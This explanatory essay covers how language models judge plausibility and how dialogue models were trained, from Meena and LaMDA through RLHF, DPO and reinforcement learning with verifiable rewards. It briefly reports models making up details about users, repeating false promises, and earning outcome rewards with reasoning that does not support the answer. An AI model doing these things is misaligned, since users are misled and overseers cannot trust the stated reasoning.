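|---|---|---|
| Typical and related, such as "doctor" | 93.5% | 100% |
| Unusual but related, such as "patient" | 72.9% | 97.4% |
| Unusual and unrelated, such as "guest" | 16.8% | 74.8% |

Gemma scored lowest on the comparison between "guest" and "medication", but even the best model scored only 42.6%. (Michaelov and colleagues say they tested 35 models, though their table of English scores lists 40.) In Mandarin, no model scored above 50% on the equivalent comparison. Michaelov and colleagues call the medication sentence impossible, but it breaks the same rule as the laptop sentence, so it is meaningless on the four-way scheme. In these cases, the models therefore mostly gave a senseless sentence a higher probability than an unlikely one.

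Larger models and longer training didn't help. Michaelov and colleagues followed the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, through their training. In the version with 1.4 billion weights, accuracy on "doctor" against "stamp" rose from 42% before training to 100% at the end, but accuracy on "guest" against "medication" fell from 46% to 25%. The model had learned which words go together, and this led it to the wrong choice in the second comparison.

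People rated the English sentences with such endings significantly less plausible than the possible ones, which counts against the objection that a medication can discover a cure in a figurative sense. The test is small, with 154 English pairs. Common words also have an advantage whatever they mean, but relatedness still had an effect after the researchers controlled for word frequency. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only base models with at most 14 billion weights. Today's assistants are much larger and have had post-training, so the result may not carry over to them, especially when someone asks them directly.

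### What the model represents internally

Lepori and colleagues looked at the numbers a model computes on the way to its probabilities. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state. Lepori and colleagues took the hidden state at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence.

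For each matched pair, such as the snow and fire sentences, they subtracted one hidden state from the other. They then averaged the differences over many pairs:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( r_i^{+} - r_i^{-} \right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the hidden states for the two sentences of pair $i$. Differences peculiar to one pair, such as those involving drinks, tend to cancel out in the average, leaving a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to the difference between the two categories. To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's hidden state by this direction, number by number, and added up the products. They assigned the sentence with the higher total to the first category.

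The directions came from sentences that broke physical laws or used abstract nouns like "yesterday". The test sentences came from other datasets and were senseless or impossible for different reasons. They included biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings, and the laptop sentence. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions classified every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on the kind of sentence that Michaelov and colleagues had found hardest, where the probabilities were systematically wrong. Both studies included Gemma 2 9B.

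The most quoted figure, roughly 85% accuracy on distinctions as fine as improbable versus impossible, comes from Brown University's announcement of the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026). The paper itself presents its accuracies in charts. Guessing between two sentences would be right 50% of the time, and a classifier at 85% still gets about one pair in seven wrong. The announcement mentions GPT-2 alongside Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, but even the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion weights, falls below the threshold. Only five of the eleven models are above it. Most of those below are versions of GPT-2, which is much older than the rest, so the threshold may partly reflect the newer models' better training data and methods.

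### Why the output blurs the difference

A hidden state can contain a distinction that the output probability obscures, because the probability depends on many things, including word frequency, style and topic. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only two, the first for how well the words suit the topic and the second for how possible the event is. The "guest" sentence has 1 and 3, and the "medication" sentence has 4 and 1. If the probability depends on the sum, "medication" scores higher, 5 to 4. Along a direction that picks out only the second number, "guest" scores higher, 3 to 1.

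Timing also matters, because the model predicts each word before processing it. When it assigns a probability to "medication", it has processed only "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", and the topic is a strong clue to the next word. After processing "medication", it may well have computed that the sentence makes no sense, but the only prediction left in the sentence is the full stop.

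Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and none of this is a fault by that standard. People don't mention events in proportion to how often they happen, and they write plenty of fantasy. A model that gave every impossible event a very low probability would be bad at predicting fairy tales.

### How closely the directions match human judgement

The distinctions appeared in the same order across increasing model size, training time and layer depth. Models first separated meaningless sentences from the others, then likely events from impossible ones, then likely events from unlikely ones, and finally unlikely events from impossible ones. Young children also struggle with this last distinction.

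Brown University also reports that the models capture human uncertainty, giving about 50% where people are evenly split between "impossible" and "improbable". These percentages come from a regression that the researchers fitted to people's answers, using each sentence's position along three of the directions and leaving out the sentence being predicted. With Gemma 2 9B's hidden states, the regression gave a 94% probability that people would call it possible to stay awake for five hours, 67% for five days and 25% for five years. The actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. A regression that used only sentence probabilities gave about 60% for all three. The hidden states therefore contain information that matches human doubt quite well, but turning it into percentages required a separate regression trained on human answers.

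It is less clear what the directions represent. The direction separating impossible from meaningless sentences correlated mainly with how easily people could picture a sentence. Since the meaningless sentences used to find it had abstract words in place of concrete ones, it might partly detect abstractness. The success with the laptop sentence counts against this, because laptops and teachers are both easy to picture. In the smaller models, probability did better than the direction at separating likely sentences from meaningless ones. Lepori and colleagues conclude that no single direction in those models reliably covered both kinds of error.

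Some evidence suggests that the directions also affect what a model writes. Lepori and colleagues added them to the hidden states of two models while the models were completing sentences. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 2B normally continued with phrases such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Adding the direction for impossible events produced "new song" and "video game", and adding the one for meaningless sentences produced "smile". But even with the direction for meaningless sentences added, Llama 3.2 3B still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat". The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They compared the altered models only with unaltered ones, so some of the strangeness may come from changing the hidden states at all, rather than from the particular direction added.

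## How were the first large dialogue models made to reply sensibly?

The first chatbots that learned entirely from data had the same training target as any other language model. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a neural network on 62 million sentences from film subtitles to predict each line from the line before it. The subtitles didn't show who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every line as a reply to the previous one.

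This worked better than one might expect. The program answered that a cat can't fly and that Cleopatra was "very regal". But when a user kept asking it to define morality, it eventually replied "i don't know what ethics is". It also said it was a lawyer when a user asked what its job was, then said it was a doctor when the same user asked what it did. Both answers about its job are likely lines in a film, and nothing in the training required them to be consistent.

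Vinyals and Le themselves called the likelihood of the next line "the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information, usually over many turns, and a model can predict the next line fairly well without doing that. Over the next seven years, researchers tried adjusting the likelihood, then improving the prediction, then training on people's ratings of the replies.

### A reply that fits every question

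In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a similar network on subtitles and listed its most probable replies to simple questions. For "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?", the top reply was always "I don't know." Names and ages appeared much further down the lists.

Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but 32% of the network's replies were one of four stock strings, including "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about". As with Meena's poor answers about the ocean, the probability was split among the good replies, whereas "I don't know" is a single string. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) notes that it is plausible after almost any question.

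Li and colleagues' remedy was to subtract the part of a reply's probability that has nothing to do with the question. If $S$ is the message and $T$ a possible reply, the usual rule picks the reply with the highest $\log P(T \mid S)$. They picked the one with the highest

$$\log P(T \mid S) - \lambda \log P(T),$$

where $P(T)$ is the probability of the reply when the model has no message to go on, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are common anyway. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary rule. With $\lambda = 1$ it is the mutual information between the message and the reply, a measure of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. (Holtzman and colleagues later used much the same correction for multiple-choice questions.)

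Suppose, with invented figures, that after "What is your name?" the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 and "My name is John" 0.008. Under the ordinary rule, the model replies "I don't know". Suppose also that without any message the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0002. The question then makes "I don't know" twice as likely and "My name is John" 40 times as likely, so with $\lambda = 1$ the name scores much higher. It also scores higher with $\lambda = 0.5$, which amounts to dividing each reply's probability after the question by the square root of $P(T)$.

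Bayes' theorem gives another way to see why the formula penalises generic replies:

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(T)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S)}.$$

A reply scores well if someone who saw only the reply could guess the message it answers. "Twenty-eight" suggests a question about age. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that "I don't know" could follow anything, which makes the question hard to guess.

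In practice, subtracting the term $P(T)$ sometimes produced ungrammatical replies, because it is high for grammatical sentences as well as dull ones. Li and colleagues therefore penalised only the first few words, which largely determine the rest. In another version, an ordinary network produced a long list of candidates, and a second network, trained to predict messages from replies, helped to reorder them. This version could only choose a good reply if the list contained one. Both versions changed only how the program chose its reply. Later work such as *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) built mutual information into the training itself.

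The replies became less dull. For "How come you never say it?", the ordinary rule gave "I don't know" and the new one gave "Because I don't want to hurt you". Human judges who compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages preferred the new method by a modest margin. However, Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer replies specific to the conversation, so this result is better evidence of more specific replies than of better replies overall.

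A reply can also be specific to a question without making sense as an answer. The new method's third-ranked reply to "How old are you?" was "Long." For "I'm losing my grip", it chose "I'm the only one in the world." The formula measures whether a reply is sensible only indirectly, through the likelihood that it started from.

### Asking people whether a reply makes sense

Li and colleagues mention that random sampling would also have made the replies more varied, but they thought it better to find the right objective and optimise it exactly than to add noise to a bad one. Adiwardana and colleagues at Google took almost the opposite view with Meena. They kept plain next-token prediction as the training objective, made the model much bigger, and sampled from it.

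Meena had 2.6 billion weights and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Each training example was a message and up to seven earlier turns. The best version reached a perplexity of 10.2 with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. One of several filters on the training data removed any message that occurred more than 100 times, which must have removed many stock replies such as "I don't know". Adiwardana and colleagues credit Meena's livelier replies to its low perplexity, but the filter probably helped too.

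To judge the replies, the team asked crowdworkers whether each one made sense in context. The workers were to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If a reply did make sense, the team also asked whether it was specific. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer would be specific.

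The team showed why the second question was needed by writing GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. Averaging the two percentages gives a more believable ranking, with GenericBot at 35% and DialoGPT at 51%.

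Adiwardana and colleagues called this average SSA, for sensibleness and specificity average. A reply that didn't make sense was automatically counted as not specific, so in effect each reply scored zero if it didn't make sense, half a point if it was sensible but not specific, and one point if it was both. The measure is fairly crude, since raters agreed with one another only 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity, and neither question covers humour, empathy or depth of knowledge.

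In the main test, people chatted with each program about whatever they liked for at least 14 turns, and raters labelled the program's replies. The basic version of Meena scored 72%, and the two best older chatbots each scored 56%. People talking to each other scored 86%. Their replies were sensible 97% of the time but specific only 75% of the time, because people also run out of things to say.

### What the link with perplexity shows

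The result that attracted most attention was a correlation between perplexity and SSA. The team trained many versions of Meena, varying the size and design of the network and the length of training, and plotted the two measures for each version. The points lay close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, so differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the human scores. Versions that were better at predicting what people wrote also gave more sensible and more specific replies. The correlation was very useful because computing perplexity costs much less than collecting human ratings.

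The correlation is across models, though, so it doesn't show that a given model's more probable replies are more sensible. Even a model that predicts well can give its highest probabilities to poor replies. When the team had Meena keep the most probable of 400 random replies instead of the usual 20, its replies became less sensible.

All the versions on the plot used the same decoding rule, and changing that rule changes the score without affecting perplexity. Keeping the best of 20 samples instead of taking just one added about 10 points. Sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens, at a slightly higher temperature, raised the basic version's score from 72% to 74%. About a third of conversations with the basic version had begun to repeat themselves towards the end. In one, Meena told a user five times that it would love to go to Japan, including when the user accused it of lying. Adding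 a rule that discarded candidates repeating an earlier turn raised the score to 79%. The full version also had a filter for offensive replies. These changes closed half of the original 14-point gap between Meena and people without any improvement in prediction.

The relation can fail completely outside this family of models. GenericBot gives a probability of zero to nearly everything a person might write, so its perplexity as a language model would be infinite, yet 70% of its replies are sensible. The correlation therefore supports only the claim that better prediction brings better conversation when networks of this kind are trained on this kind of data and sampled in this way. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a human-level score might be within reach if perplexity fell further, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

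### Training the model to predict its own ratings

Google's next large dialogue model was LaMDA, which later became famous because a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient. The paper *LaMDA* (2022) describes models with 2, 8 and 137 billion weights, trained on 1.56 trillion words, about half of which came from public forum conversations.

Before any further training, LaMDA replied much as Meena did. It drew 16 candidate replies at random and picked one by a score based on likelihood and length. With this rule, increasing the model's size nearly 70-fold, from 2 billion to 137 billion weights, raised the share of sensible replies by less than four percentage points, from 76.6% to 80.2%. The paper doesn't plot these scores against perplexity, but larger models trained on the same data normally predict better.

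The LaMDA team then changed the criteria by which the program chose its replies. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and other crowdworkers judged whether each of its replies was sensible, specific and interesting. "Interesting" meant that the reply was likely to catch someone's attention or was witty, unexpected or insightful. Five people judged each reply, and at least three had to agree that it had a quality for that quality to count. The paper reports 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, probably because only half the turns were the model's.

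These ratings were added to training examples, each consisting of the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality and a 1 or a 0. A model trained on such examples can estimate how people would rate a new reply. The probability it gives to "1" after the label for sensibleness is its estimate of how likely raters are to find the reply sensible. The same network writes the replies and predicts the ratings, in both cases by predicting the next token.

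When a user wrote something, the finished system first generated several candidates. It discarded those whose predicted safety rating was too low, having learned from a separate set of 8,000 rated conversations, and ranked the others by

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Suppose the model gives the candidate reply "I don't know" a probability of 0.95 of being sensible, 0.05 of being specific and 0.02 of being interesting (the numbers are invented). Its score is (3 × 0.95) + 0.05 + 0.02 = 2.92. A fuller answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40 scores (3 × 0.90) + 0.85 + 0.40 = 3.95, so it ranks higher although it is slightly less likely to be sensible. The ranking doesn't take into account how probable either reply was as a piece of text.

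The weight of three keeps this from favouring lively nonsense. Under the rating rules, a reply that wasn't sensible couldn't count as specific, and one that wasn't specific couldn't count as interesting. If the model's predictions respect those rules, neither of the other two probabilities can exceed the first, and a reply with a probability $p$ of being sensible scores at most $5p$. To beat the bland reply's 2.92, it needs a $p$ above 0.58. An answer like "Long" to a question about someone's age would presumably fall well short of that. (Reward models, which developers use to train later assistants, also score replies by predicted human judgement, though they learn from comparisons between replies.)

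Ranking can't help if all the candidates are poor, which had also limited Li and colleagues' reordered lists. The LaMDA team therefore also used the predicted ratings to choose training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original data, kept the 800,000 predicted to be safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model further on those. People had rated far fewer replies, so the predictions extended their judgements to much more text, in which the likely reply was also one the model rated as good.

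The table shows the percentage of replies that raters gave each label. "Supported" is the share of replies making factual claims that raters could back with a known source.

| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, prediction only | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 45.0 |
| 137 billion weights, prediction only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 57.9 |
| 137 billion, after training on quality and safety ratings | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 67.9 |
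| 2 billion, finished LaMDA | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 53.0 |
| 137 billion, finished LaMDA | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 73.2 |

The finished small model was slightly more sensible than the large one trained only to predict, and far more specific. The paper estimates that prediction alone might need a model several orders of magnitude larger to reach 92.3% sensibleness. Size also had little effect on safety, which rose from 84.8% to 88% between the smallest and largest prediction-only models but reached 95.2% in the finished one. When asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the prediction-only model answered "Uranium," which is quite a likely reply on a forum, while the finished model told the user to see a doctor.

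The team saw a similar difference when both versions played Mount Everest. Asked for its height, the prediction-only model stayed in character but didn't answer, replying that the user was "probably not worthy of such information… yet". The finished model gave the height. Raters found 65% of the finished model's replies as Everest helpful, compared with 18% of the prediction-only model's, although both stayed in role in at least 85% of their replies.

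These are big improvements, but the raters in the test answered the same questions as the raters whose judgements LaMDA had learned to predict. The test conversations were new, so LaMDA hadn't just memorised which replies people liked. The scores show that it had learned to give replies that rate well on those questions, but they don't show whether the questions measure good conversation. LaMDA also outscored people on interestingness, but those people were crowdworkers with little reason to make an effort, and the paper calls this a weak baseline. The paper also lists faults that remained after training, such as repeatedly promising to answer a question later or making up details about the user.

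### When a sensible reply is false

Meena's raters were supposed to mark false statements as not making sense, but they could do so only if they noticed the mistake. In one conversation, Meena's output said that it lived in southern Arizona, "so there's plenty of surfing to be had". Anyone who knows that Arizona has no coast will spot that error, but others are much harder to catch.

A member of the LaMDA team asked the model what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The first draft of its reply praised them, rated the later work above the earlier, and included the claim that Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró. The draft is sensible, specific and interesting, but the claim about Miró is wrong, because he had been active since 1918 and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. Most raters would not have known this, so a ranking rule learned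 from their ratings would have had no basis for marking the draft down.

The team therefore had the model research its drafts before replying. They gave crowdworkers a search system, a calculator and a translator, and asked them to check the model's factual claims and rewrite its replies to match what they found. LaMDA then learned to imitate them. After writing a draft, it could either query the tools or reply to the user, and it continued until it replied or reached a limit, which was four queries in this example.

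For the Gascoigne draft, LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and got back a passage from a gallery's website about Gascoigne's late start as an artist. It repeated the query and got the second result, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. The final reply left out Miró and mentioned the flower arranging instead. The search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim about Miró, but LaMDA had learned from the crowdworkers to replace unsupported claims with ones that had a source.

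The table's last column shows what the paper calls groundedness, which is the percentage of replies making factual claims that had support for them. This is unrelated to grounding through perception and action. Groundedness rose from 67.9% to 73.2% with the research step, while sensibleness hardly changed. More than a quarter of the finished model's replies with factual claims still had no support, even though over 90% of its replies made sense to raters. The two figures come from different sets of conversations, so one can't simply subtract them. Because groundedness leaves out replies without factual claims, a model could raise its score by making fewer claims. The team therefore also measured supported claims as a share of all replies, and this rose from 50.5% to 62.3%.

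Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) caution in *LaMDA*, Google's announcement of the model, that support from a known source doesn't guarantee accuracy. The examples in the paper support this. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but shortly afterwards said that he had brought back moon rocks. In another, a user had 184,624 apples, gave away 18,371 and asked how many were left. LaMDA had a calculator available, but it answered 6 and linked to a homework website, where 6 was presumably the answer to a different question about apples.

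## What do preference training and reinforcement learning optimise?

LaMDA generated several candidate replies and used predicted ratings to choose one. Later developers used human judgements to change the model's own probabilities, so that it was likely to generate a good reply directly. More recently, they have also rewarded models for results that a program can check. Under that scheme, LaMDA's incorrect answer of 6 apples would receive no reward, however sensible it sounded.

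### A score learned from comparisons

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) begin *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* with much the same complaint as Vinyals and Le, that predicting the next token on a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

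The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to predict them. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. The loss was the same cross-entropy as in the original training, applied to different text, but prediction and human approval already began to diverge. After one pass through the data, the model got worse at predicting new examples. Ouyang and colleagues still made 16 passes, because people preferred replies from models trained for longer.

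For the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and reply. The numbers get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

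$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made get high probabilities. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the probabilities.

The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which limits how accurate such a score can be. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on those of the others, the models predicted the preferred reply 69.6% of the time. A reward model could predict a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor could.

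The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts instead of by copying examples. The model wrote replies to customers' prompts, the reward model scored each complete reply in place of the contractors, and training made high-scoring replies more probable. This stage therefore needed no new human labels.

In the main comparison, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. As with LaMDA, learning from human judgements made up for the difference in size.

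LaMDA's tests left open whether the model had just learned the tastes of its own raters. Ouyang and colleagues checked their own model for this by bringing in contractors who had produced no training data. These contractors' preferences were about the same as those of the labellers who had produced it. But both groups came from the same agencies, and over 96% of the data was in English. The paper describes the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers.

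### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The contractors compared replies that the model was already likely to write. On very different text, the reward model's scores may mean little, and training that only maximises the score can end up producing such text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, usually the one after supervised fine-tuning, and $\pi$ is the new model, training tries to maximise

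$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{average of } \log \frac{\pi(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_0(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})},$$

where both averages are over the new model's replies. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference costs.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, with old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta$ be 1. A model that doesn't change gets an average reward of 0.5 and pays no penalty. A model that always gives the third reply gets a reward of 2 but pays a penalty of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3, so it ends up with −0.3. The best result lies in between, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its general form:

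$$\pi^*(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_0(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) \times e^{\,\text{reward}/\beta}$$

The number $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For $\beta = 1$, the three replies get weights of 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities. The resulting model scores 0.77 on the objective. The table also gives the result for a weaker penalty.

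| Reply | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Likelihood therefore stays in the objective as a starting weight that the reward multiplies. With $\beta = 1$, the second reply is still more probable than the third, although the third has twice the reward, because the second started out three times as probable. A reply with an old probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

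Developers usually set $\beta$ much lower. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range. At 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a reply's relative probability by about 22,000. A reply that was initially ten times less probable than another therefore needs only 0.23 points more reward to become equally probable, which is a small handicap between two sensible replies. But a short string of random tokens can easily be $10^{50}$ times less probable than a sentence, and would need more than 11 extra points. With a penalty of this size, the old probabilities mainly keep the output recognisable as language, and the reward determines which well-formed reply is favoured.

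Preference training can make a model choose one reply almost every time, even when a sizeable minority of people prefer another. Slocum and colleagues consider two replies that start out equally probable, where 80% of people prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of about 1.4. Dividing by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 13.9, and $e^{13.9}$ is about a million, so the optimal model gives the first reply about a million times as often as the second, or 99.9999% of the time. This is one reason assistants' replies can be so alike.

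Real training may stop well before it reaches the optimum, so the formula describes the direction of training better than the finished model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Developers can also add other terms to the objective. Reward training made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a term for the likelihood of ordinary pre-training text. The main version of InstructGPT was therefore still learning to predict such text while it learned to earn reward.

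Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also works backwards. If a model is optimal for some reward, one can calculate that reward from how far each reply's probability has moved:

$$\text{reward} = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_0(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the three logarithms are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 shifted down by 0.77. The shift doesn't matter, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences. Direct preference optimisation uses these logarithms in place of the reward model's scores and trains the language model itself to predict which reply people preferred. In theory it reaches the same optimum without using a separate reward model or generating new replies during training. In experiments with models of up to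 6 billion weights, it did at least as well as the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

Human judgement has become a smaller part of the process since then. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift towards using language models as judges, partly because human judgement is expensive and partly because people often don't agree well enough on complex reasoning or code to give a clear signal. In those areas, developers can often replace the judge with a test of whether the answer is right.

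### Rewarding a correct result

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became prominent with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long workings before they answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic version. The model writes its working and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is optional.

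The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other checkers, including compilers and programs that verify mathematical proofs. It traces the method to earlier work in which researchers asked models for intermediate steps, sampled several solutions and trained on the successful ones.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempts score (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones,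 including any sound steps they contain.

This target differs from both likely text and approved text. A solution with two false starts and several remarks like "Wait, that can't be right" is unlikely to appear in a textbook and might tire a human judge, but it gets full reward if the final answer is correct. A short, elegant solution gets no reward if a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method as standard for mathematical reasoning, reports its effect on style. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a base model used the word "Wait" about 0.3 times per response. Its reinforcement-trained version used it about 5.7 times, and its responses were twice as long.

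Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee good reasoning, though. As *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it with reasoning that doesn't support the answer or had no part in producing it. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which rules out questions like "Why do you like the ocean?" Even for code, a user may care about the explanation as well as the test results. One solution is to combine rewards, for example by running the tests first and then having a learned judge score the response's style and safety.

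### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

The formula for the optimum only rescales existing probabilities, which suggests that post-training selects among things the base model could already write. But the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so learning to solve some problems changes how it handles others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the model gains new abilities.

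Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. They allowed many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

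A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on that problem to 90%, which greatly helps someone who wants one answer but barely changes the chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If the same training made the model abandon an unusual method that another problem requires, the trained model could solve fewer problems than the base model when both are allowed 256 attempts.

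To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the working for the school mathematics problems that a base model had solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. They also found the same crossover in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass every test. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from the base model and remained within its limits.

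Zhang and colleagues looked for the change in individual tokens. Their base model, with 4 billion weights, solved 10.0% of AIME problems per attempt, and its trained version solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the text, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered roughly 90% of the improvement. Making the base model begin every response with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself.

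This is weaker evidence for selection than the base model's 96% share of the text suggests, because a single borrowed token can change everything after it, and the mixed responses were nearly as long as the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the improvement by favouring responses to which the base model already assigned higher probability. This helped on an easier test but gave no consistent gain on AIME. That fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that a model's more probable answers to a given question are mostly no more likely to be right. If reinforcement learning selects, it selects by correctness, which the base model's probabilities predicted poorly.

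Other experiments found something closer to a new ability. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, but never showed it the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also concludes that such training can combine simpler steps the base model could already do into complex solutions it lacked.

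Qu's own experiments with three small models help to reconcile the two sides. Some versions could reliably do each step on its own but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not improve them. After a little training on worked examples that combined the steps, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. The same training can therefore appear to add abilities or only to sharpen them, depending on what the model could do beforehand.

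If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from it, because every reward equals the group average and every attempt gets a score of zero. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a teacher model write solutions to a few problems that the model being trained solved rarely or never. They trained the model on these solutions before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend the limits of a base model, but at least some of the new strategies here probably came from the teacher.

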